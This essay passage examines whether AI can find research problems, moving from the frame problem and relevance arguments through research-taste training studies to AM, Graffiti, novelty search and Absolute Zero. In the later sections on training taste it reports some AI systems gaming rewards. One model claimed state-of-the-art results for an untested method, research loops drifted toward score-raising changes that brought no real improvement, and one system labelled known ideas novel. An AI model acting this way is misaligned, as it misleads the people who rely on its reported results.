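Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, think that even abduction would not be enough, because a reasoner must decide what matters before making any inference. When a car won't start, a mechanic can guess that the battery is dead only because someone has already divided the car into parts with functions.

In AI this difficulty goes back to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They asked how a program that reasons in logic could keep track of everything an action does *not* change. Painting a door doesn't move it, for instance, but a program needs a way to infer this without a separate rule for every such fact. Philosophers then widened the question to how anyone knows which facts are relevant.

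Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem with three robots, each of which must rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first knows that the bomb is on the same wagon as the battery, but doesn't realise that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along. The second works through the consequences of moving the wagon one by one, and the bomb goes off while it is still checking irrelevant ones, such as whether the walls will change colour. The third does nothing but list the irrelevant facts it intends to ignore.

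Hubert Dreyfus had raised a similar objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and developed it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought that people usually pick out the relevant facts through a sense of the situation they already have, rather than by searching a list. That sense comes from their bodies, needs and upbringing, and he thought nobody could write it down as a set of rules.

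Roli and colleagues turn this into an argument about all algorithms:

1. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
2. Living things nevertheless find new uses.
3. An algorithm can work only with the categories that someone gave it.

Proponents of this view conclude that living things do something no algorithm can. Their main example is an engine block. It can power a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on a corner. Someone who knows that it makes a good paperweight cannot infer from this that it will crack a coconut.

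The first premise is plausible, but a method can exist without a complete list of what it can produce. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a vocabulary and a grammar will produce as many as anyone wants. Roli and colleagues anticipate a similar objection with a Lego example. Fixed bricks allow endless combinations, but once a child has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what the pieces are. A program that represents only whole bricks would fail here, but one that represents the plastic as shapes and forces could deal with a cut brick that nobody had described to it.

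They also concede that a program could work out that an engine block can be used to crack a coconut from three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. General knowledge can therefore yield uses that nobody listed. A future use might still depend on a property the program doesn't know about, but people have the same difficulty. Nobody could have thought of a use for radioactivity before Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896.

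The second premise is well supported for people, chimpanzees and crows. Roli and colleagues say bacteria must also have the ability in a more limited form, but they infer this from their theory and did not observe it.

### Whether learned categories count as given

The third premise fits the planning programs that Roli and colleagues describe, whose designers wrote down every object and action. It fits a language model much less well, because the model formed something that works like the categories "coconut" and "hard" while learning to predict text, without anyone entering them.

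Roli and colleagues have a reply. They say that the designers still fix a learning system's categories *implicitly*, by choosing the variables, the training conditions and the function that scores success. But this stretches the word "given" a long way. An alphabet of 26 letters doesn't settle what anyone can write with it. If "given" covers everything that a system's starting equipment allows it to learn, people work within given categories too, because genes and sense organs fix their starting equipment. If it covers only categories that someone wrote down in advance, the premise is false of language models. No single reading makes it true of language models and false of people. (The idea that a machine can do only what its makers put into it goes back to Ada Lovelace, and Turing answered her in 1950.)

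This objection leaves standing the weaker claim that learned categories can be extended only to a limited degree. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, hold that language models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, guided by the context of the request. They present this as a middle position between mere parroting and advanced reasoning. On this view, researchers would have to measure how far a model can extrapolate. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) makes the related complaint that language models can't go on learning incrementally after training. Most deployed models do differ from people in this way, although a model can use a new word that the user defines in the prompt, and engineers could let a model keep learning.

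The old difficulties also remain. *ProRAC* (2025) describes tests in which models had to work out the effects of actions, and the models' mistakes resembled the frame problem and related problems. However, some models did much better than others, which one would not expect if a barrier applied equally to all algorithms.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, offer a different defence of the third premise. They argue that algorithms operate in a "small world" where every problem is already well defined, while organisms live in a large one and have to define their own problems. A program that tried to decide what is relevant by searching for the best answer would first have to choose where to search. That choice is itself a search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end. Since organisms can pick out what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude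 that they can't be doing it by algorithm.

The regress arises only if every choice of where to search needs a further search to justify it. Evolution gives an infant a starting tendency to look at faces, which the infant never has to justify. Training can give a model starting tendencies in much the same way. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the model's tendencies came from outside it, but the infant's tendencies did too.

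Their conclusion also depends on holding algorithms to a stricter standard than organisms. They show, at most, that no formal method can pick out what is relevant in every possible situation. Organisms can't do that either. People often overlook what matters, and the research that Sabbah and Li reviewed found that people add constraints that weren't part of the problem. If organisms only need to do well enough, an algorithm could be judged by the same standard.

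Roli and colleagues themselves raise the most practical objection, which is that an algorithm might mimic an organism so well that no experiment could distinguish the two. They answer that their theory explains more about living things, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be true, but an algorithm that perfectly mimicked a scientist would still find the same problems the scientist would.

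### Having something at stake

The argument about relevance rests on a simpler one about caring. A fact is puzzling only to someone who wants it to make sense or needs something to work. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things can set their own goals because they continually make themselves. Jaeger and colleagues trace motivation to fragility and mortality, since an organism that stops looking after itself dies. On this view, a language model has nothing comparable to lose, so it has no reason of its own to find anything puzzling, and any goal it pursues came from somebody else.

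This is plausible as a claim about the motivation of present models, but it doesn't follow that they lack the ability to find problems. A bored referee can find a serious gap in a paper on a subject he dislikes because an editor asked him to look. Euler solved the Königsberg puzzle even though he thought it banal and nothing in his life depended on the answer. An instruction to look for anomalies might give a model enough direction, even if it never cares what it finds.

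Defenders of the argument could reply that caring produces the ability over time. Einstein worked on gravity for eight years, through exhaustion and several wrong theories, and an indifferent person would probably have given up. But software can keep an agent working even if the agent wants nothing. A fear of death also doesn't determine which question about gravity a person asks. If culture and education can direct a scientist's interest to subjects so remote from survival, it isn't obvious that the interest must begin with survival.

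Balani and Panda try to connect motivation to ability more tightly. They propose that a system can produce a genuinely new axiom only if being wrong costs it something physically:

∂E/∂ε > 0

Here E is the energy an operation uses and ε is the error in its output, so the condition requires larger errors to use more energy. A language model with fixed weights does not meet it, because a false sentence takes no more energy to produce than a true one. The paper cites tests in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 100% of familiar physics tasks right but only 17% of unfamiliar ones, while the uncertainty in its word choices barely changed. That is a real weakness in an older model, because its uncertainty was a poor guide to whether its answers were right.

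The condition itself is much less convincing. It measures error as the distance from the truth, which no brain has access to. A person who is confidently wrong doesn't burn extra energy until something goes wrong, and the same can be true of an AI agent, which takes more steps when a test of its code fails. Balani and Panda's second example, Boltzmann, counts against the condition, because he suffered professionally for defending atoms even though he was right. They propose tests for their idea but have not carried them out.

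Krenn and Champion ask, as open questions for designers, whether a machine with an artificially limited life would be more motivated to explore, and whether curiosity and surprise need a biological body or only something that plays the same role.

### What each argument would rule out

If Zahavy's argument works, it rules out language models that learn only from text, but not systems with a body, and a simulated body in a simulated world would apparently be enough. In mathematics it rules out very little, because he leaves open what would take the place of physical experience there.

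The relevance argument rules out all digital computers. Roli and colleagues explicitly include robots, since a robot's control program is still an algorithm, but they allow that machines built from living cells might be an exception. Only this argument would make the difference between people and computers permanent, and it rests on the premise that fits language models worst.

If the argument from stakes is right, a machine that doesn't make and maintain itself has no goals of its own, even if it has a body. But the argument gives no good reason to think that such a machine couldn't find a problem when asked. Balani and Panda's version would exclude language models with fixed weights but allow hardware in which correcting a larger error takes more energy. Their claim covers only the physical sciences, not mathematics or computer science.

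## The view that the difference is not fixed

People still pose most of the problems, but many researchers doubt that this will last. In *How AI Is Redefining Research*, Davidson and Evans quote computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri as saying that posing new problems is a task for humans "as of now". His lab at the University of Texas at Austin is already building early systems meant to have some sense of what is interesting in mathematics. The argument that such systems could succeed is much older than language models.

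### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She did expect it to help science indirectly, because mathematicians would have to recast their formulas for the Engine and might see new things in them as they did so.

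Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that she was describing the one machine she knew, and that other machines might not be like it. To the broader claim that a machine can never do anything new, he replied that people can't be certain that they do either. Work that seems original may only be the growth of a seed that a teacher planted, or the result of following well-known general principles.

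He also reported that machines often surprised him. This is the weakest of his replies, because a faulty calculator can surprise its owner too. But the good point behind it is that people can know all of a machine's rules, and even have written them, without knowing what follows from them.

Turing's replies remove one reason for thinking that machines can't find problems, but they don't show that any machine can. For example, a program that multiplies enormous numbers gives answers that nobody had before, but it doesn't find problems.

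Later in the paper, Turing compared minds to piles of uranium, a comparison that bears more directly on adjacent problems. A neutron entering a pile below a critical size sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance grows. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, so that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical, so that a single idea could lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could build a supercritical machine.

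Suppose each problem a researcher works on suggests, on average, *r* new ones worth pursuing. If *r* is 0.9, one starting problem leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 problems in all before the chain ends. If *r* is 1.1, the average number of new problems grows with every round, reaching nearly seven in the twentieth. A modest improvement could therefore turn an AI agent that always runs out of good problems into one that often doesn't, which might look from the outside like a difference in kind.

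### Searching for the question

Herbert Simon gave a more detailed account of how a machine might arrive at a problem. In his 1973 paper, he argued that when a solver works on one small part of an ill-structured problem, what the solver notices brings back facts, aims and constraints from memory, and these change the problem. For example, an architect sketching a large window might remember that the client hates heat, so the problem now includes providing shade.

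On this view, finding a problem is also problem-solving, but in a larger space. In an ordinary search, the solver moves between possible answers to a fixed question, while in this larger one the solver can also change the question.

Take a country whose only coins are worth 3 and 5, where shops give no change. Can a customer pay exactly 7? With no fives, the customer would need to make 7 out of threes, and with one five there would be 2 left to pay. Neither works, so the answer is no. Now let the solver change the question as well:

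| Move | New question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about all amounts | Which amounts are impossible? | 1, 2, 4 and 7 |
| Ask for the extreme case | What is the largest impossible amount? | 7 |
| Change the coins | What is it for coins of 3 and 7? | 11 |
| Look for a rule | Is there a formula for coins of *a* and *b*? | *ab* − *a* − *b* fits both cases |
| Look for an exception | Does it work for coins of 4 and 6? | No. It gives 14, which is 4 + 4 + 6, and every odd amount is impossible |
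| Add a coin | Is there a similar formula for three coins? | Mathematicians have proved that no finite list of polynomials covers every case |

The exception leads to the missing condition that the two coin values must have no common factor above 1. The last question is a real research question. A program could take every one of these steps, so Simon's argument is a good account of where questions come from.

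The difficulty with these moves, as with Pólya's, is that they also lead to questions such as which impossible amounts contain the digit 4. With six moves available at each step, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of five moves, and most of them lead to dull questions. A program can check an answer to the original puzzle exactly, but in the larger search it needs a way to score questions. For instance, it might give a higher score to a question when the pattern so far predicts the wrong answer. The question about coins of 4 and 6 would then score very highly.

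Without a good score, calling problem-finding a search explains very little. Writing *Hamlet* is a search through strings of letters, but knowing that doesn't help a playwright. The moves may also be too limited. Someone who thinks only about coins and amounts can find the exception, but needs the idea of a common factor to explain it. Simon would have said that people manage with rules of thumb and that a program could use them too. That is plausible, but it depends on whether someone can define a good enough score or a machine can learn one.

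### The regress objection

If a designer writes the score, a critic can say that the machine still chooses its problems by the designer's standard of what is interesting. Letting the machine revise that standard doesn't seem to help, because it has to judge the revision by a further standard, which the designer also wrote. Even with more levels, the designer still chooses the final standard.

Like the regress about relevance, this one applies equally to people. To choose a standard for a reason, a person must already have another standard. Nobody can go through an endless series of such choices, so everyone's first standards must have come from something other than their own choice. The philosopher Galen Strawson used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, but the regress about standards applies to people even if he was wrong about responsibility.

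It isn't hard to say where people's standards come from. Evolution made them curious about some things more than others, school taught them what counts as a physics problem, and their field and its funders influence which projects go ahead. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* describes some of the effects. In 2014 Mario Krenn and his fellow doctoral students in Vienna spent months failing to design an experiment that would let them observe a particular quantum state. Krenn's program Melvin produced a design overnight, and it eventually worked. The design was asymmetric while the state they wanted was symmetric, and their adviser, Anton Zeilinger, suspected that the team had missed it because they were biased. Nobody had told them to look only at symmetrical designs. (Krenn did give Melvin the target, so this isn't a case of a machine finding a problem.)

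Funders impose more visible limits. Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, told Quanta Magazine that work using AI gets funded and published more easily, and wondered what was going unfunded as a result.

Part of the objection is correct, since a designer sets a machine's standard deliberately, whereas evolution has no intentions. That may matter for whether the machine's goals are really its own, but it doesn't make the machine's questions worse. Parents can set out to raise a child who loves number theory, and the child may still find excellent problems in it.

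Critics can also ask how far a machine's standards can move from where they began. Turing raised a similar question when he asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules already determine how it will react to anything that happens. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily, and he compared this to the United States Constitution. A machine with fixed rules for learning can therefore end up with standards that its designer neither wrote nor foresaw. But most deployed language models keep much the same standards after training, while a researcher's can keep changing throughout a career.

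The most serious remaining point is about variety. A research field contains thousands of people with different teachers, interests and rivalries, so one person may study what another overlooks. A million copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Developers could train many different models instead, but copying one is much cheaper. The reply that nobody chooses their first standards doesn't solve this problem.

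### What training rewards

If machines can in principle find problems to work on, the most obvious explanation for their current weakness at it is their training. Reinforcement learning favours tasks whose results can be checked, and it may take years to tell whether a research question was worth asking.

In *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October lecture at Caltech, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) attributes AI's recent successes in mathematics to features of the field that led AI companies to prioritize it. Proofs are objectively verifiable, they need no physical experiments, and there is a large body of good data to learn from. Because companies put less priority on work that lacks one or more of these features, AI's ability is "extremely jagged", astounding at some things and inadequate at tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. Tao finds this unevenness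 within mathematics too. Mathematicians may disagree about which mathematics is interesting, he notes, so there is no agreed score for questions that a model could train on.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to rapid progress on verifiable tasks, but in their own trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

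We would expect a gap of this kind if the training explanation were right, but also if finding problems required something that language models lack, so the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. It would help to know whether skills learned in one area carry over to others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asks Arvind Narayanan what would follow if training on games and code also improved performance where data are hard to collect, and he agrees that this is the sort of thing to watch for. If it happened on a large scale, models might become good at finding problems without being rewarded for it.

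Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, offer a different version of the training explanation. They trace AI's uneven abilities to brain functions, such as abduction, that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Research taste may be similar. The literature rarely records which questions scientists dropped or why, so a model trained on every paper ever written might still learn little about how scientists choose questions.

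### Attempts to train research taste

A more direct test is to change the reward and see what happens. This also has a practical purpose. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) points out that AI agents can propose machine-learning experiments much faster than anyone can run them. Predicting which ones will succeed would therefore save a lot of computing.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two methods for a research goal did better on most of the benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 pairs of methods and gave it summaries of earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, its accuracy rose from about 52%, roughly the same as guessing, to 77%.

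Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs in their own areas, with five people voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the model on 29. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy is about 50% to 77%, so this is weak evidence that the model is better than experts.

Training the model on bare outcomes worked, but training it on its own written reasoning left it at about 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor, since the model had been close to guessing when writing it. The result still suggests that a model can learn part of research taste without anyone writing that taste down as a procedure. This was only part of research taste because other people supplied the goals and benchmarks, and the model judged methods rather than questions.

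In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the reward. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers, each matched by field and period, to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% scored by GPT-5.4, a much more general model. The model was equally accurate on papers from 2025, published after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics.

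Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge of the same kind to train a second model, which proposes follow-up ideas to a given paper. Three other language models rated its ideas above those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Training with a judge that hadn't learned from citations still gave a figure of 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so their quality is unknown.

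### Taste or popularity

A model that predicts citations may have learned what is popular rather than what is good. Tong and colleagues defend their measure with David Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But Hume wanted judges who were practised and free of prejudice, and a citation count includes everyone who cites a paper, for whatever reason. Papers may collect citations just because their topic is fashionable or their laboratory is famous. The improvement remained when the researchers compared papers with similar topics, or papers linked to the same faculty member. This rules out the simplest explanations, but a model could still be learning which kinds of idea are fashionable within a topic.

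In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Tong and colleagues' judge on recent papers reduced to a question, a motivation, a method and a plan for experiments. When a conference had accepted one paper in a pair and rejected the other, the judge picked the accepted one 51.6% of the time. Tong and colleagues had reported 88.5% for their best model on pairs with different review scores. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the drop is that the earlier one used abstracts, which often report results that a plan can't include. On pairs that differed in citations, the judge reached 60.6%, as one would expect if it had mostly learned popularity, although reviewers' decisions are also a noisy measure of merit.

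Xin and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of reviews, citations and artificial comparisons. It scored 67.8% on the review pairs and 72.4% on the citation pairs, compared with 58.0% and 58.8% for GPT-5.5 without special training. A better reward therefore seems to produce better judgement, as the training explanation predicts. They also found that existing systems often failed to recognise ideas that were not new. They gave four systems 50 ideas from papers that were already public, and the systems rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel. One system rated every idea as novel, even though it had found the original paper in 80% of cases.

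The problem is worse when a model learns to *write* ideas that score well. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model to take a research goal and propose ideas that would attract citations. Three OpenAI models compared its ideas with those in the original papers, and the share judged impactful by majority vote rose from about 31% to 52%. But the judges disagreed widely. GPT-4.1 approved 82% of the trained model's ideas, and GPT-5.1 only 20%. In one example, the trained model claimed state-of-the-art performance on two datasets for a method it was only proposing. It seems to have learned what influential papers sound like. Kale and colleagues warn that citations can reflect popularity, institutional advantage and dominant paradigms.

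Rewarding a model for ideas that work when tested avoids the popularity problem but creates a different one. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an AI agent carried out a model's ideas, and the model was rewarded based on the results. The average result improved but the best ones didn't, because the model settled on simple ideas. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in automated research loops, towards changes that reliably raise the score even when the system is no better. A scientist who cared only about publishing something every month might behave similarly.

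Even testing for taste requires someone to decide what good taste is. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models read about a project and choose what to do next, and the right answer is whatever the project's own researchers proposed. In one case, training had made a system settle on simple ideas. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 suggested changing the way the system learned, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B suggested a better agent that could carry out more complex ideas. Only GPT-OSS's answer matched the researchers' proposal, but both suggestions seem sensible, so marking one wrong mainly tests whether a model's judgment matches that of those researchers.

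Even if the gap can close, it may still be large today. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, reported in November that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also cite an analysis concluding that AI's taste in *experiments* has been improving very quickly since December 2025 and already exceeds that of human experts. The comparison is rough because the two findings come from different fields and different tests. But if the reward is what holds AI back, one would expect its taste in experiments to improve first, because it can become clear within days whether an experiment was a good choice, while it often takes years to tell whether a question was.

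## Programs and agents that choose their own problems

A program that can score problems can use the scores to decide what to work on next. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, scoring problems by hand-written rules, novelty, difficulty and surprise. More recently, they have also let language models choose what to work on without a score.

### AM's rules of interest

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that was not given a theorem to prove or a question to answer. Douglas Lenat wrote the program for his doctorate at Stanford. It began with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as equality and union, and about 250 rules of thumb, but no concept of number.

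Each concept was a form with about 25 blanks for examples, generalisations, conjectures and so on, and all AM did was fill in blanks. Some rules filled them, some created new concepts and others proposed further tasks. Every proposed task went on a list with the reasons for doing it. AM scored each task from its reasons and carried out the one with the highest score.

By its 65th task, AM had defined numbers, multiplication and divisors. This is how it got from there to a famous theorem:

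1. In task 65, AM worked out the divisors of 26 numbers. For example, 6 has the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6.
2. One of its rules was that extreme cases are worth a look, so task 66 was to find numbers with very few divisors. No number had zero divisors and only the number 1 had one. AM found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and all 11 were squares.
3. In task 67, AM took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors, and each root had exactly two. It put the chance of a coincidence below 1 in 1,000 and raised its interest score for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user told AM to call them "primes".
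4. In task 79, AM listed the ways to write 12 as a product (12, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4) and drew 13 conjectures from the list. Two of them held for all 26 numbers it tried. One was that every number has a product made up only of primes.
5. In task 80, AM found that each number above 1 has only one such product.

This is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. AM could not prove it, but no one had asked it to look for the theorem. The same line of development, with addition in place of multiplication, led AM to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

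The steps are much like Pólya's moves, and they show that a program can go from one problem to an adjacent one without anyone stating the problems for it. But Lenat cut several tasks from this excerpt as tangential, and after Goldbach's conjecture AM studied numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way, which Lenat thought was probably fruitless. On its own, AM found no mathematics that was new to the world.

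The ranking of tasks seems to have mattered. When Lenat made AM alternate between its best task and a random one, it ran at half the speed, as one would expect if the random tasks contributed almost nothing.

### What AM owed to its author

Lenat supplied AM's starting concepts, rules and scores. He thought it would be unfair to include a rule that could guide AM in only one situation. But Haase, who examined and partly rebuilt the program, found in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM used one crucial rule only once.

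AM's rule for loosening any concept with few examples took it from sets to numbers. AM started with a test for whether two lists are equal, which compares their first items, then their second items and so on. Few pairs of lists pass, so AM loosened the test by dropping the comparison of items, leaving only a check that the two lists have the same length. The crucial rule, CANONIZE, then replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T. Any list of three things became T T T, and Lenat named these rows of T's "Numbers".

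CANONIZE couldn't do anything further with the concepts it produced. Haase thinks that rules like this contributed to AM's eventual failure, because a discovery program can keep going only if it can build new concepts from the ones it has already found. The rule didn't mention numbers, so calling it a cheat would be too harsh. Still, AM's most important step depended on a rule that it never used again and on a person who could see that a row of T's might stand for a number.

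Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, used AM to illustrate their complaint that AI researchers often build large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gives others little to build on. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance. The differing accounts of how AM discovered primes support their criticism. In Lenat's excerpt, AM looks for numbers with very few divisors. According to Haase, it found that some but not most factorisations were pairs, then looked for the numbers these came from. Both accounts may be right about different runs, but it should be easier to tell how a program made its best-known discovery.

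The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, but a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

Lenat tried to explain why AM stopped making progress. He first thought it needed new rules of thumb for the new fields it opened up, since rules about sets are little help with primes. He therefore built Eurisko, a program that treated its own rules as more concepts to vary and test. In *EURISKO* (1983), he reports that finding new rules this way was much harder than he had expected, and that he learned from the difficulty why AM had worked.

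AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and it created new concepts by changing that code slightly. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful one, as when the test for equal lists became a test for equal length. But small changes to the code for a rule of thumb almost always produced a useless rule. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conclude that the choice of representation has a crucial role in forming theories, and ask where the meaning of such discoveries "really resides".

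If this diagnosis is right, some of AM's apparent taste came from Lisp. The list of concepts given to a program should therefore include the language it uses to represent its ideas, even though nobody designed Lisp to contain prime numbers.

Lenat's remedy was a new language in which small changes to a rule usually made sense. Eurisko then found some useful rules and designs in the eight fields he tried, which ranged from number theory to naval fleets. This partly answers the regress objection, since Eurisko could revise some of its own standards, but only after a person had reworked the language. Its attempts to rewrite the code that controlled it always produced bugs.

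### Graffiti's conjectures

Mathematicians had little reason to study AM's conjectures, because they already knew the good ones. They did study the conjectures of Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s. In *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, DeLaVina counts about eighty papers inspired by them, some by leading mathematicians such as Paul Erdős and László Lovász.

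Graffiti worked on graphs, which are networks of vertices connected by edges. It stored a collection of graphs and numbers describing each one, such as the largest number of edges meeting at any vertex. It generated inequalities between these numbers, discarded any that failed for a graph in its collection, and kept the rest as candidate conjectures.

One well-known example is the conjecture that the average distance between two vertices in a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of vertices with no two joined by an edge. In a chain of four vertices, the average distance is about 1.67 and the largest such set has two members, so the inequality holds. Fan Chung proved it for all connected graphs in 1988.

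Finding true inequalities was the easy part. One of Graffiti's formats was I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter could be any of 20 selected quantities or the number 1. There are more than 50,000 ways to fill it in, and most of the true ones are dull. More than half of the program therefore consisted of filters:

- If a ≤ b and b ≤ c were already on the list, Graffiti dropped a ≤ c.
- It dropped a conjecture about a special class of graphs if the same inequality also held for a wider class.
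- It could favour inequalities between different kinds of quantity. The largest and smallest numbers of edges at a vertex are close relatives, so a link between them counts for less.

The Dalmatian heuristic, a filter from the 1990s, discarded new conjectures based on their mathematical strength. Later programs have continued this work, including the one described in *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (2024).

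People supplied Graffiti's graphs, quantities and formats, and told it which class of graphs to study. Fajtlowicz also chose which conjectures to announce. He would examine the output, add counterexamples to the stock of graphs and run the program again, and he announced conjectures only after a few rounds. He said he held others back because he couldn't estimate their value and didn't want to announce too many that were true but trivial. The eighty papers therefore reflect his taste as well as the program's filters.

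He rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session, so some false conjectures were bound to pass. *A Computational Attack on the Conjectures of Graffiti* reports testing more than 200 of Graffiti's conjectures against every graph with up to ten vertices, about 12 million in all, and finding new counterexamples. This is only a mild criticism, because a false conjecture can still be worth refuting.

### Searching for novelty

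AM and Graffiti both relied on somebody's idea of what is interesting in mathematics. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley instead tried rewarding a program for doing something it hadn't done before, which requires much less knowledge of the subject.

They worked in evolutionary computation, where software makes many slightly different candidates, keeps the best and varies them again. "Best" usually means closest to a goal. Suppose the candidates are controllers for a simulated robot that has to get out of a maze, and each one's score depends on how near the exit the robot finishes. If there is a dead end right next to the exit, controllers that steer the robot into it will score well, and later candidates will mostly be variations on them. The way out may begin by leading away from the exit, so controllers that only start along it get low scores.

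Novelty search ignores the exit. It compares where a robot finished with where earlier robots finished, and the score is the average distance to the *k* nearest of these places. *NOVELEAT*, a project that combined novelty with a goal, gives the formula, which amounts to

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances. Take *k* = 3. A robot in the crowded dead end might be 1, 2 and 3 centimetres from its nearest neighbours, for a score of 2. One that finished in an empty corridor might be 20, 25 and 30 centimetres from its neighbours, for a score of 25, even if it is much further from the exit. The dead end soon stops paying, so the search spreads out until some robot happens to reach the exit.

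Lehman and Stanley (2011) found in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search did significantly better than the usual goal-based search at navigating a maze and at getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk. They conclude that "some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective".

They argue more broadly that the more ambitious a goal is, the less measuring closeness to it helps a search. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* raises the possibility that chasing a goal sometimes prevents a search from achieving anything remarkable. Something similar can happen in science. In 1820, someone who wanted to talk to people across an ocean might have funded louder speaking trumpets. That year, Hans Christian Ørsted observed that an electric current moves a compass needle. His observation would have scored close to zero as progress toward that goal, although the telegraph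 and the telephone depend on the effect he found.

This is a good argument against judging every step by its distance from a remote goal, but a weaker one against having goals at all. Einstein's goal was to extend relativity, and he probably would not have reached it sooner by looking for whatever was unlike his previous work.

Novelty search also depends more on human choices than the slogan about ignoring objectives suggests. The researchers built the maze and chose to measure novelty by a robot's final position. If they had used the exact sequence of wheel movements instead, the search could have kept finding new ways to drive into the same wall. They also knew where the exit was, so they could tell when the search had succeeded. Research results can be new in far more ways, and there is usually no known endpoint, so a search for novelty alone would mostly find things that are new but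 not worth pursuing.

### Tasks at the edge of ability

Another possible standard is difficulty. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a way to train a language model on tasks that it both proposes and solves.

Each task involves a short computer program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 7. There are three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output.
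- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it gets several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

For the first two kinds, the model looks at some earlier tasks and writes a new program and input. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. Ordinary software then runs the program to get the correct output. It also checks that the code is valid and that newly written programs are safe and give the same result every time. Nobody has to write the tasks or mark the answers.

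The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. A task earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. A task that the solver gets right in 2 attempts out of 8 therefore earns 0.75. One success earns 0.875, but trying for it is risky, because a slightly harder task may get none and earn nothing. If the solver's chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the average reward over eight attempts is

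(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest when *p* is about 0.26. The proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about once in four attempts, and as the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder ones.

This is sensible for training, and it resembles part of how scientists choose problems. Kuhn thought that researchers look for puzzles that are likely to have solutions. But difficulty is a poor guide to whether a problem matters. A program that scrambles a word by an arbitrary rule could receive a reward of 0.75, while an elegant puzzle that the solver always gets right would receive none.

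"Zero" means that the model was given no outside training tasks, but it had already learned from human text, and people chose the three kinds of task, the programming language and the reward. "Abduction" also has a narrower meaning here than in Zahavy's argument, because the solver looks for an input to a program it can read and doesn't have to invent a new kind of explanation.

### Looking for surprises

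*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program whose work is closer to ordinary research. The program receives a dataset but no question, and it looks for hypotheses whose results will most change a language model's beliefs, as measured by Bayesian surprise.

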